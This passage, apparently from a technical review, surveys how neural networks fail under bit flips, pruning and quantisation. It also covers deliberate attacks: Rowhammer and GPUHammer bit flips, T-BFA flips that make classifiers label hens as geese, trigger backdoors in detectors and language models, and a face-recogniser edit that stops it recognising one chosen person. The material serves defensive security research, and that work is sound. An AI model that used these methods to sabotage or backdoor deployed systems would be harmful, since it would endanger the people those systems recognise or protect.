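Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar values, and an edge-detecting filter has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so the two terms have opposite signs and partly cancel. This cancellation makes the number of faults in a network a poor guide to how badly it performs, and a network that recovers some accuracy may still have all its faults.

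### When a model loses its language

Galil and colleagues found similar fragility in language models. Two sign flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to zero, and the model kept repeating the sentence "I'm going to help you with the solution". After 27 random sign flips, however, it still solved 70% of the problems.

A single random flip of the top exponent bit reduced the same model's accuracy to 6%. Whether random damage was mild or catastrophic thus depended only on which kind of bit changed. The model is divided into many specialised parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, but damage to one expert can also affect tokens it does not process. In an example that the researchers examined closely, the damaged expert processed only about 4% of the tokens, but the answer was gibberish from the first word because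 the expert had helped process the question and later tokens drew on its corrupted output.

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) damaged vision-language models by silencing units. They worked with LLaVA-1.5-7b, which has 32 language layers and is an earlier version of the model in Yang and colleagues' naming study. They ranked units by how strongly they responded to photographs of ten kinds of object, silenced them in that order, and asked the model to describe new photographs.

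Silencing four units in the language model reduced its answers to empty or meaningless strings. The same four units, two in the second layer and two in the second-last, had this effect for dogs, cars, apples and all the other objects. The researchers measured the loss of language by perplexity, the inverse of the probability that a model typically assigns to each token of a text (1 means certainty). For photographs of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to about 14,400. Silencing four randomly chosen units had a negligible effect in repeated trials. The collapse also occurred when the input was text alone, so it was not a failure of vision.

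In a related lesion, the collapse required silencing five units. As the researchers silenced the first four, the match between the model's descriptions and the pictures worsened, while perplexity stayed nearly constant. Silencing the fifth destroyed the model's language, although extrapolating from the first four steps would have suggested a slow decline.

Damage to the parts that process images had a different effect. Lu and colleagues had to silence 17% to 30% of the vision encoder's 98,304 units before the descriptions matched the pictures no better than unrelated text. Perplexity had by then risen only a few-fold, which they interpret as a loss of sight with language preserved. The language part of another model, InstructBLIP, was more robust and collapsed only after losing 1,000 units or more. Its module connecting images to language was more fragile, and silencing 30 to 150 of the module's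 9,216 units made the descriptions irrelevant.

Neither kind of damage amounts to selective recognition loss. The researchers tested a model damaged using the ranking for dogs on photographs of dogs, and did not report whether it could still describe a car. The four units in LLaVA weren't specific to a category, because the order of silencing hardly depended on the object. The lesion that removed Topo-Omni's ability to recognize faces involved many more units but spared other categories, so again the size of a lesion doesn't reliably predict what it removes.

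### Bit flips in real hardware

Memory chips sometimes make errors when they write, hold or read data. Computers normally repair these errors with error-correcting codes, which store extra bits alongside the data. According to Qin and colleagues, the codes take up 10% to 20% more storage and slow down the loading of a network, so a designer may want to weaken them or leave them out. Accidental errors reach the weights only where the codes are missing or there are too many errors to repair.

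Attackers can flip bits deliberately through Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips that lets one program disturb data belonging to another. Hong and colleagues simulated such attacks on VGG16, using a database of flips that other researchers had recorded on 12 sets of memory chips. Even when the simulated attacker had no control over which bits of the program changed, the attack did severe damage in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs per chip set. It succeeded in 24 runs on one set but only one on another. The program crashed in only 6 of the 300 runs. A damaged network usually keeps running and returning labels, so the absence of a crash doesn't show that its weights are intact.

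That study concerned ordinary computer memory, but large networks usually run on graphics cards, which have their own memory. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (named in the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*) showed that this memory is vulnerable too. *GPUHammer* reports the first successful attack of this kind on a separate graphics card, with eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000. On the GPUHammer website, the researchers state that one such flip reduced the accuracy of each of five ImageNet networks to below 1%.

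iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack* lists the five networks, the same ones in which Hong and colleagues had estimated the share of vulnerable weights. The flips struck the top exponent bit, so the result on real hardware agrees with the earlier prediction. SecurityWeek reports that Nvidia confirmed the finding and referred its customers to error correction. The demonstration makes the threat credible but does not show that it is common. The researchers found only eight flips on the card, and to do harm they first had to place the network's weights where the flips occurred.

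### Which failures a tester would notice

A general collapse is easy to detect. A network that normally labels 80% of photographs correctly will get ten out of ten wrong by chance only about once in ten million tests, so ten photographs of any kind are enough to reveal a collapse. With a language model, one question may be enough. A fall from 80% to 72%, which just reaches Hong and colleagues' threshold, would normally take a few hundred photographs to detect. The tester doesn't need to guess which ability is missing, as they would if the network had lost a single category, but does need to test the network after the fault has occurred.

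Single flips can also cause errors that are much harder to notice. In a small additional experiment, Hong and colleagues took one image from each class and looked for flips that would give it a particular wrong label while reducing the network's accuracy by less than 5%. They tested two digit-recognition networks and the CIFAR-10 version of AlexNet. Such flips were rarer than those that cause general damage, but they were not hard to find. In the smallest network, 141 different flips each caused an image of a 4 to be labeled as a 6. The researchers report results only for the chosen images, so the other 4s may or may not have been mislabeled too.

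Five flips in the last five layers of ShuffleNetV2 lowered overall accuracy by 1.14%, whereas a single early flip made it collapse. Losing 11 of 1,000 equally accurate classes would lower overall accuracy by about as much as the five later flips did, and Galil and colleagues report no class accuracies that would rule out such a loss.

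## Compression that harms a few classes and spares the average

Developers routinely compress a network by altering its weights to make it small enough for the device that will run it. Compression differs from random damage because the developer chooses the changes based on their effect, and from targeted damage because the developer tries to keep the overall effect as small as possible. Even when the overall effect is small, most of the harm can fall on a few categories.

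### Fewer weights, or shorter ones

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, which removes their contribution to every sum. The usual rule is to remove the weights with the smallest absolute values because, as *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) explains, they contribute less to the output. The curvature formula for sign flips points the same way. Setting weight w_i to zero changes it by half as much as a sign flip would, so the loss rises by a quarter as much, or about

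½ · w_i² · H_ii.

Quantisation keeps the weights but stores each one with fewer bits. An 8-bit format has 256 possible values, so the computer rounds every weight to one of them. The network then takes up a quarter of the space it needed at 32 bits per weight.

Phones and embedded devices have little memory and power. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) write that many of the algorithms on a phone are probably compressed. Popular software libraries include both methods. A developer could instead train a small network from the start, but such networks have generally been less accurate than large ones pruned to the same size.

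Compression can save less than expected. In *GHOST-Q*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) quantised three vision-language models from 16 bits per weight to 8 and 4. The 4-bit versions needed about 65% less memory, but every quantised version ran slower than the original on the graphics card they used.

### Thirty networks at each level

Hooker and colleagues first called their study *Selective Brain Damage*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 30 times without pruning and 30 times at each pruning level, gradually setting 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the weights to zero during training. Each run started from new random weights. They needed repeated runs because two networks trained in the same way already differ in which classes they recognise best.

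For each network, the researchers subtracted overall accuracy from each class's accuracy. They then used a statistical test to compare the 30 pruned networks with the 30 unpruned ones, class by class. A class whose accuracy fell exactly as much as overall accuracy would not count as changed.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes that changed significantly | Images whose most common label changed |
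|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, first method | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights, second method | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing 70% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than two points but shifted accuracy on more than a third of the classes relative to the average. The lowest counts in the table, 68 and 58, are weak evidence of any effect, because about 50 of 1,000 classes would seem to have changed by chance alone at the threshold the researchers used.

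The counts also include classes that did better than the average, although the losses were much larger than the gains. With 30 networks on each side, the test can detect small but consistent changes, so a class can be among the 637 even if the networks had not lost it. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, no level of pruning changed more than two. The researchers suspect that even the pruned networks had enough weights for such a simple task.

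They conclude that quantisation does less uneven harm than pruning. They mainly compare 8-bit weights with 90% pruning, which removes a larger share of the network. Pruning 70% is a fairer comparison, since it keeps 30% of the weights and 8-bit storage keeps 25% of the original bits. Quantisation still did better, changing 119 or 144 classes, while pruning changed 372.

### Images near the borderline

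The last column of the table counts what Hooker and colleagues call pruning identified exemplars. These are images whose most common label among the 30 compressed networks differs from that among the 30 uncompressed ones. Even 16-bit storage, which barely changes the weights, produced about 2,000 of them. Many of these disagreements are therefore probably near-ties, where the most common label could change with any new set of networks.

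At 90% pruning, 5,136 images changed label, about a tenth of the test set. An unpruned network labelled 40% of these images correctly, compared with 77% of all images. To find out why, the researchers asked 85 volunteers to examine 1,230 images without telling them which ones had changed label. Of the changed images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The official label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the changed images and 9% of the others. Some of the apparent harm is therefore disagreement with labels that a person would also dispute.

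Pruning also made the networks more sensitive to poor image quality. Brightness changes reduced accuracy to 69.5% in unpruned networks and 64.1% in 90%-pruned networks. Impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the image, reduced it to 42.2% and 25.3%. A compressed network that performs well on clean photographs may therefore do much worse on photographs from a cheap camera.

### Why the same change costs one class more

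Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain the uneven harm by two properties that a class has before pruning. Let δ be the change that pruning makes to the weights. For class *a*, let g_a be the gradient of the loss on that class's images alone, and λ_a the greatest curvature of that loss in any direction. Apart from smaller terms, the added loss R(a) satisfies

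R(a) ≤ |g_a| |δ| + ½ · λ_a · |δ|².

The gradient of the total loss is close to zero at the end of training, but the gradients of single classes need not be. They only have to cancel out. With two classes of n_a and n_b training images,

n_a g_a + n_b g_b = 0, and so |g_b| = (n_a / n_b) · |g_a|.

The smaller class has the larger gradient. The network also tends to be less certain about that class's images, which affects the curvature. If the network gives an image's correct label the probability *p*, one part of the curvature is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This part is greatest at *p* = 0.5, where the network is undecided, and falls to zero as the network becomes certain.

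Suppose a network has learned to tell cups from people using 900 photographs of cups and 100 of people. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for a typical cup and 0.60 for a typical person. Let the gradient for cups have length 0.1, so that the gradient for people has length 0.9 and points the opposite way. Let the curvature be 10 · p(1 − p), with 10 chosen arbitrarily, and let the size of the change, |δ|, be 0.5. The table shows what happens if the change points along the gradient for people and both classes have their full curvature in that direction.

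| | Cups | People |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature λ | 0.475 | 2.4 |
| Added loss from the gradient | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| Added loss from the curvature | +0.06 | +0.30 |
| Total added loss | +0.01 | +0.75 |
| Probability of the correct label, before and after | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.60, 0.28 |

The last row gives the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability. The network now labels a typical person as a cup and is still almost certain about cups. Averaged over all 1,000 photographs, the loss rises by only 0.08. The two gradient effects cancel exactly in that average, because 900 × 0.05 equals 100 × 0.45. To a first approximation, then, the average loss of a fully trained network does not change when accuracy shifts from one class to another.

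A change in the opposite direction would have reduced the loss for people by 0.15 and raised it for cups by 0.11. A large gradient makes a class sensitive to pruning but doesn't determine whether the class loses or gains. The formula of Tran and colleagues gives only an upper limit on the harm. This fits the finding that some ImageNet classes improved relative to the average. Class size isn't the only cause either, since *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) cites a proof by Good and colleagues that pruning distorts class accuracies even when the training data are balanced.

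Tran and colleagues tested their account on UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 photographs of faces, using a network that sorted them into five ethnic categories. "White" made up 42% of the photographs, and its accuracy held steady or rose as they removed more weights. "Others" made up 7%, had a larger gradient and greater curvature from the start, and lost much of its accuracy. This agrees with the theory, but there were only five categories and they also differed in difficulty, so the test cannot separate the effect of a category's size from that of its difficulty.

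### A class lost and restored

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned a vision transformer, DeiT-III, and tracked 100 ImageNet classes. Before pruning, he searched the network for each class's circuit, a set of units and attention heads that can reproduce the network's decisions about that class when average values replace everything else. The circuits overlapped, and a typical one contained 15% of the units and heads.

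After Zhang removed 70% of the weights in one step, without retraining, accuracy on the American alligator class fell from 92% to 48%. When he restored only the removed weights inside the alligator's circuit, accuracy returned to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, measured by the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

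The pruning rule ranks weights by their size and typical input, not by class, yet it removed weights that the alligator class depended on heavily. An attacker would have had to search for those weights. A developer who prunes the household robot's vision to fit a cheaper chip could unintentionally weaken its recognition of people in the same way, with no sign of a fault.

Developers usually retrain a network after pruning. After losing 70% of its weights and retraining for two passes through the training images, the transformer reached an overall accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 81.6% for an unpruned copy retrained the same way. The remaining differences between classes were small, about as large as those caused by retraining alone. At 90% pruning, the differences were mostly real effects of pruning, and two pruning rules harmed largely the same classes. But overall accuracy had also dropped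 to 61.5%, a loss that ordinary testing would detect. In this transformer, retraining therefore left little of the hidden harm that Hooker and colleagues describe, or at least little that could be detected by testing a single network.

Zhang also found that, at 90% pruning, the size of a class's gradient had a correlation of about 0.37 with its loss of accuracy. Gradients therefore have a real influence, but a developer could not rely on them to predict which classes pruning will harm.

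Other recent work suggests that the harm depends heavily on how a network is pruned. *Input-Layer Starvation* reports that in small networks that detect intrusions into connected devices, most of the damage to particular classes came from how the researchers pruned each layer, and was avoidable. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) removed whole layers and trained a new final layer for each task. On two sets of images from unfamiliar domains, two of the pruned model families usually did better than the originals, so pruning does not always make a network more fragile. One model in the same study scored 41.67% by giving every image the most common of three labels, so it never recognized the other two categories. This happened mainly because its new final layer had received too little training.

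### Compressed vision-language models

Quantisation corrects some of a vision-language model's answers and introduces errors in others. Five of the six compressed models that Rehman and Shafique studied scored within two points of their originals on a general test of 1,500 questions. The 4-bit version of one model, Idefics3, gained 0.4 points on that test. A one-by-one comparison of answers to POPE's questions about which objects are present showed that it got 257 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 145 right that the original had got wrong. Its accuracy on POPE fell by only 1.2 points, although 402 of 9,000 answers had changed between right and wrong.

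These results confirm that a steady average can hide changes, but not that the changes fall on particular categories. The researchers did not sort the 257 new errors by object, so the errors could be spread across everything in the pictures or concentrated on a few things. Some compressed models also improved on a second test of whether objects were present.

Damage can also build up before any answer changes. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) points out that quantisation can narrow the gap between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" without reversing it. An accuracy test would not detect this, but a slightly darker photograph might then change the answer.

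### What the remedies cost

Tran and colleagues propose constraining training so that every group has the same loss as the whole. A stricter version also equalises gradients and curvature, but takes more than ten times as long. In one test, they applied the simpler version before and after pruning and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst age groups in UTKFace.

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy without and with the remedy | Gap between groups without and with the remedy |
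|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6%, 52.5% | 17.9, 17.0 points |
| 50% | 54.5%, 54.1% | 18.6, 14.4 points |
| 70% | 52.9%, 50.8% | 15.2, 15.6 points |
| 90% | 55.9%, 48.4% | 13.4, 7.3 points |

The remedy worked at 50% with little loss of accuracy but did not help at 70%. At 90% it nearly halved the gap but lowered overall accuracy by 7.5 points, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the best group did worse. The method also requires the developer to decide beforehand which groups to protect.

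Newer tools build such goals into the compression itself. *FairCompressAgent* (2026) automatically searches for a compressed model that meets set requirements for accuracy, efficiency and fairness between two demographic groups. But it averages accuracy over classes, so the result might barely change if the model stopped recognizing one class in both groups. For vision-language models, *Beyond Reconstruction Loss in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) presents a way to choose rounded weights that better preserves the original model's correct answers and introduces fewer new errors.

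The simplest precaution is to test the original and compressed networks on the same images and group the changed answers by class. The number of images per class limits how small a change this can detect. With 50 per class, as in ImageNet's validation set, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly six points. That is enough to detect a drop like the one for the alligator class, but not the smaller changes that Hooker and colleagues needed 30 networks at each compression level to find.

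## Flipping stored bits so that one class is taken for another

Zhang's pruning rule accidentally halved a network's accuracy on alligators. An attacker can cause such a loss deliberately by finding which stored bits to flip, and can also choose the label the network gives instead. Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) did this to image classifiers in *T-BFA*, making one label hens as geese by flipping 27 bits.

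Their networks stored each weight in 8 bits, as a whole number from −128 to 127 multiplied by a fixed step, so no flip could push a weight outside that range. But flipping the top bit still moves a weight by half its range, for example from 5 to −123. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *DeepNcode*, ran this attack and two others thousands of times, and about 80% of the changes they recorded in 8-bit networks were to the top bit.

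### Three aims

The simplest attack in *T-BFA* aims to make the network give every image the same label. A narrower one aims to make it label images of one class, the source, as another, the target, regardless of what happens to the remaining classes. The third version, which Rakin and colleagues call stealthy, comes closest to selective recognition loss because it also tries to keep the remaining classes correct.

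Let ℓ(x, y) be the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to label *y* for image *x*. The stealthy attack looks for flips that minimise

(the sum of ℓ(x, target) over images of the source class) + (the sum of ℓ(x, true label) over images of all other classes).

If the network gives a photograph of a hen a 5% probability of being a goose, that photograph adds 3.0 to the first sum. Once the probability reaches 90%, the photograph adds only 0.1. The second sum grows whenever a flip lowers the probability the network gives to the correct label for another image. Without the second sum, the formula describes the plain one-to-one attack.

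The two sums can conflict. Suppose a flip adds Δ to the weight from feature *j* to the "goose" score. That score then rises by Δ · a_j for every image, where a_j is the feature's activation on that image. If hens activate the feature strongly, ducks and swans probably do too, and the network may start to classify them as geese as well.

The search adds one flip at a time. It uses gradients to find promising bits and keeps the flip that lowers the total most. It stops when nearly all held-out images of the source class receive the target label, or when this share has not changed for three steps.

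### Hens labelled as geese

Rakin and colleagues picked hen and goose at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested three networks. The table gives the average accuracy that remained after each attack.

| Network | Before the attack | All classes to one | Hen to goose, other classes ignored | Hen to goose, other classes preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 59.5% |
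| ResNet-34 | 75.5% | 0.1% | 23.7% | 58.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 34.0% |

In the main result, the researchers flipped 27 of ResNet-18's 88 million bits, which left it with an accuracy of 59.35% and made it label the hens as geese in all 25 test photographs. The search had not used these photographs, but 25 is a small sample. An attack that worked on 89% of hens would still succeed on all 25 about one time in twenty, so this one may not work on every hen.

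The attack was not well hidden. Accuracy fell by 9.9 percentage points, of which errors on hens could account for at most 0.1. The drop was equivalent to losing about 140 classes of average accuracy. It would also have exceeded Hong and colleagues' threshold for severe damage, a loss of a tenth of the original accuracy. A tester who knew the original accuracy would usually notice the change with about 200 photographs of any kind, but the overall score would not show that hens were affected most.

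The aim of preserving the other classes helped a little, since ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 32% without it. It may have helped so little because the search used too few examples. The second sum included only 25 photographs from other classes, so at least 974 of the 999 other classes had no photograph in it, and a flip could ruin recognition of those classes without raising the total.

Rakin and colleagues instead suggest that a small network has too little capacity to satisfy both aims. MobileNet-V2, the smallest of the three, did lose the most. But ResNet-34 lost 17 points and ResNet-18 lost only 10, even though ResNet-34 has almost twice as many weights, so size does not explain all of the difference.

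Researchers also use "stealth" in more than one sense. Galil and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker changes very few weights, and they accept that the victim may notice worse performance and even suspect an attack. By that standard 27 flips are stealthy, but they are not if the damaged network has to pass an ordinary accuracy test.

### Whether similar classes are easier to confuse

Hens and geese may be an easier pair than a person and a coat stand because both are birds, but a single pair is not enough to show this. Rakin and colleagues provide better evidence from CIFAR-10, where they tried all 90 combinations of source and target among the ten classes. They used a small network, ResNet-20, and the plain one-to-one aim. Every combination succeeded, with an average of between 1 and 7.4 flips.

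If the class numbers follow the usual order, making the network classify cats as dogs took 5.0 bit flips on average, but making it classify cats as trucks took only 2.0. The published counts, averaged by kind of class, show little sign that similar classes need fewer flips.

| Change of label | Average number of flips |
|---|---|
| One animal to another | 2.3 |
| An animal to a vehicle | 2.4 |
| One vehicle to another | 3.0 |
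| A vehicle to an animal | 2.9 |

The choice of source class mattered more. Ships needed an average of 5.2 flips, and cars only 1.4. Similarity probably matters so little because flipping a top bit changes a weight enough to overwhelm the initial difference between two classes' scores. Rakin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the counts come from one trained network. Still, the counts give no reason to think that the visual difference between people and furniture would keep a network from confusing them.

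These plain attacks were often conspicuous because they also lowered accuracy on the other classes, from 91.9% to 76.1% in one case and to 11.6% in another. The stealthy attacks left it between 31.3% and 88.3%, depending on the pair of classes. Rakin and colleagues use the best of these results, 88.3%, when they compare their attack with earlier ones. A larger network, VGG-11, kept between 48.3% and 90.1%, compared with 91.6% before the attack. At its best, the attack removed nearly all recognition of one class and lowered accuracy on the others by only a point or two, which is close to a purely selective loss.

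In both CIFAR-10 networks, the stealthy search flipped bits only in the last layer. The feature vectors therefore stayed unchanged, as in the toy network, and new weights in the last layer would restore the lost class. When the researchers ruled out changes to the last layer, the attack still succeeded with fewer than 30 additional flips. Those flips must have changed the feature vectors, but it is unknown whether the source and target classes had then merged.

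### One photograph instead of a class

Bai and colleagues aim only to change the label of one chosen photograph, a narrower goal. Their objective also has two parts. The first raises the target class's score to a set distance above the highest score that any wrong class had before the attack, and lowers the true class's score to a set distance below it. The second preserves the labels of a sample of other images. They also limit the total number of flips.

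They attacked an 8-bit ResNet-18 1,000 times, each time starting from the undamaged network and choosing a photograph and a wrong label for it. All the attacks succeeded, using 7.4 bit flips on average, and overall accuracy fell from 69.50% to 69.41%. A VGG network trained on ImageNet needed about 70 flips and lost even less accuracy. The damage was much harder to notice than in the hen experiment.

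The results on CIFAR-10 make the attack look less precise. Changing the label of one CIFAR-10 photograph lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet by 4.0 points and that of a VGG network by 7.1. Losing an entire class would lower either network's accuracy by about 9 points. The attack alters the weights of two classes, which make up a fifth of the images in CIFAR-10 but only 0.2% of those in ImageNet, so the same harm to them barely affects average accuracy on ImageNet. A network could therefore lose the photograph's whole class on ImageNet and still show only a small fall in accuracy.

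Bai and colleagues also ran *T-BFA* on single photographs. On the 8-bit ResNet-18 it succeeded in 79.3% of attempts, with about 25 flips, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points, compared with 9.9 in the hen experiment. Mislabelling one photograph is easier than mislabelling a class, but Bai and colleagues also gave the search 512 other photographs whose labels it should preserve, instead of 25. In a separate test of their own method on CIFAR-10, they found that using more such photographs, up to about 200, markedly improved the remaining accuracy. A class attack that used more of them could therefore probably preserve more accuracy than the hen attack did, and so be harder to notice.

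### An independent test

Velčický and colleagues needed working attacks to test a defence that stores weights in a new way. They repeated most experiments 100 times for each network and dataset, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

For VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-100, the single-photograph attack worked only once in 200 attempts, and the researchers left that experiment out of their results. They report an average of 148.5 flips for the version with 4-bit weights, so the failure seems to concern the 8-bit version. Bai and colleagues had succeeded on every photograph with their own VGG networks, but they had adjusted the attack's settings for each case. In their tests, the attack succeeded less often when it put too much emphasis on preserving the classification of other images. Unsuitable settings may explain the failure, though the network may also have been harder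 to attack.

The stealthy class attack failed more widely. The table gives the results for 8-bit networks. Success is the share of held-out source images that received the target label.

| Network | Images | Average success | Average number of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 16.3 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 5.6 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 5.7% | 4.0 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.2 |

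For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues had reported success rates of 93% to 99%. Velčický and colleagues attribute the low rates to the rule that stops the search when success has not changed for three steps. The flip counts support this explanation, since the shortest runs in each of the three failing settings ended after exactly three flips. The plain attack on the same VGG-11, which continued until it succeeded, needed at least 42 flips. If the first few flips leave every source image with its correct label, success stays at zero and the stealthy search stops. A longer search might have succeeded, so these failures are weak evidence that the networks can resist the attack.

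Rakin and colleagues needed about 3 flips to make VGG-11 give every image the same label, while Velčický and colleagues needed 82. For ResNet-20, the averages were 5 and 22. Two networks with the same design can have very different weights after training, so the number of flips needed for one does not reliably predict the number needed for the other.

### People as the victims

CIFAR-10 has no class for people, so none of the attacks on it could turn a person into an object. CIFAR-100 has five: baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Velčický and colleagues ran 400 plain one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-100 networks with randomly chosen source classes, and all of them succeeded. About 20 should have had people as the source, nearly all with a non-human target such as an animal or a piece of furniture. Their tables do not separate the results by class, so this is indirect evidence that changed weights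 can make a classifier mistake people for objects. It is not evidence that the rest of the classifier would keep working, because plain attacks do nothing to protect its other abilities.

Even indirect evidence is scarce for detectors. There appears to be no published attack that changes a detector's stored weights so that it stops recognising people but still detects other things, although one may exist. The closest studies differ from such an attack in what they change or in when the failure appears.

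In *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection*, Sistla and colleagues (2025) flipped bits to slow detectors down. With 31 flips, they interfered with the step that removes duplicate boxes and delayed the output by up to 71.6 milliseconds, about 20 times the normal time. Such a delay could be dangerous in a car, but it is not a loss of recognition.

*DETOUR* (2026) uses "person" as its target class. It defines one attack that makes a chosen class disappear from a detector's output, and another that gives every object the same label. Both are backdoors, so they depend on a trigger in the image. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) studies backdoors in segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, and warns that an attack could, for example, make a model label pedestrians as vehicles.

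Most of the recent bit-flip attacks that researchers call "targeted" plant backdoors, which Yan and colleagues' definition also covers. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, by Li, Meng and colleagues, presents a backdoor that needs only one flipped bit. In *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon*, the attacker plants a backdoor in vision transformers by altering the numbers that scale whole groups of weights. *TFL* (2026), an attack on language models, comes closer to a selective loss without a trigger, because it aims to make the model answer chosen questions falsely and unrelated ones correctly, typically with fewer than 50 flips.

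The method in *T-BFA* could plausibly work on detectors too. A detector's head also computes a score for each class, so changed weights could lower the score for "person" in every box. The detector might then give a box another label, or discard it if no class scored high enough. But detectors use many of the same features to find objects and to name them, so it is uncertain how much else such a change would damage.

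### What the attacker must know and change

Rakin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's design and weights, can compute its gradients, and has some test images. The attacker does not need the training data and cannot alter the images the network receives. Bai and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows where the weights are in memory and can flip any bit there.

Damaging a classifier in general requires less information than making it mistake one class for another. Galil and colleagues disabled classifiers without any photographs, but they still had to read and change the weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) relaxes even this requirement by attacking the few parameters that a network stores with more bits, where a flip at almost any position can do harm. A class attack needs images of the source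 class, or some other information about it, because the attacker has to distinguish the bits that affect recognition of that class, such as hens, from those that affect every class.

The attack also requires particular bits to flip. For one kind of memory module, the 2026 study estimates that an attacker would have only a 0.26% chance of being able to flip one specific bit, but at least a 94.8% chance of being able to flip some bit among the more sensitive parameters. A search can sometimes find substitutes for bits that will not flip. Rakin and colleagues carried out a stealthy attack on a real computer, in which two flips made a VGG-11 network label 98.6% of one CIFAR-10 class as another while keeping 80.6% accuracy on the rest.

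The number of flips is limited because the attack changes a model while it is in a computer's memory. Someone who can replace the stored model file can change as many weights as they like and choose their new values, instead of flipping single bits.

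## Editing a face recogniser so that it fails on chosen people

Someone who can replace a stored model file can do much narrower damage than an attacker who flips a few bits in memory. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, multiplied the last layer of a face recogniser by a suitable table of numbers. The recogniser then stopped recognising one chosen person but recognised everyone else about as well as before. They needed some photographs of that person, but no training, gradients or photographs of anyone else. They call the edit a backdoor, although only the person's own face in an ordinary photograph triggers it.

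### How a recogniser compares two faces

A face recogniser must handle people who were not in its training data, so it decides whether two photographs show the same person rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels, as a classifier does. The same network turns each photograph into a feature vector, and a simple rule compares the two vectors. Engineers call this design a Siamese network. A border gate can use it to compare a traveller with a passport photograph, and the police can use it to link sightings of a stranger on two street cameras.

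The comparison depends only on the directions of the vectors. The angle θ between feature vectors y_1 and y_2 satisfies

cos θ = (y_1 · y_2) / (|y_1| |y_2|),

where |y_1| and |y_2| are their lengths. The system answers "same person" if the angle is below a threshold. Some systems instead scale both vectors to length 1 and measure the distance between them. This amounts to the same test, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ.

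Zehavi and colleagues worked on FaceNet, which converts an image of 76,800 numbers into a vector of 512 numbers. Training makes the vectors for one person's photographs point in similar directions, forming a cone, and pushes different people's cones apart.

The researchers describe two effects. "Shattering" a person makes the recogniser fail to match two photographs of them, so a camera system can neither find them on a watch list nor link separate sightings of them. "Merging" two people makes the recogniser match a photograph of one to a photograph of the other, so either could travel on the other's passport.

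### Removing one direction

Let u be the average direction of the chosen person's feature vectors, scaled to length 1. To shatter that person, the edit subtracts from every feature vector y its component along u:

y′ = y − (u · y) u.

Mathematicians call this a projection. If u points to the north pole of a globe, the projection drops every vector onto the plane of the equator. For two vectors a and b of length 1,

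a · b = (a · u)(b · u) + a′ · b′.

The left side is the cosine that the unedited recogniser uses, and the edit deletes the first term on the right. For two photographs of the chosen person, that term accounts for most of the similarity. The remainders a′ and b′ reflect how each photograph differs from the person's average, for instance in lighting or pose, and may have nothing in common. For two photographs of somebody else, a · u and b · u are usually close to zero, so deleting their product changes little.

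Suppose a recogniser has only three features and a threshold of 45°. Anna's three photographs have the feature vectors (0.2, 0.1, 1), (−0.1, 0.2, 1) and (−0.1, −0.3, 1). Ben's two have (1, 0.2, 0.1) and (1, −0.1, −0.1), and Cleo's one has (0, 1, 0.1). Anna's vectors average (0, 0, 1), so removing her direction sets the third number of every vector to zero.

| Photographs compared | Angle before the edit | Angle after the edit |
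|---|---|---|
| Anna's first and second | 18° | 90° |
| Anna's first and third | 28° | 135° |
| Ben's first and second | 20° | 17° |
| Ben's first and Cleo's | 78° | 79° |
| Anna's first and Ben's first | 72° | 15° |

Anna's photographs no longer match one another, while Ben's still do and Cleo remains distinct from him. In the last row, what is left of Anna's first photograph, (0.2, 0.1), happens to point almost the same way as Ben's, (1, 0.2), so the recogniser mistakes her for him. Such chance matches are common when only two dimensions remain, but should be rare with 511. Zehavi and colleagues measured accuracy only on other people, so their figures do not show how often a shattered person matches someone else.

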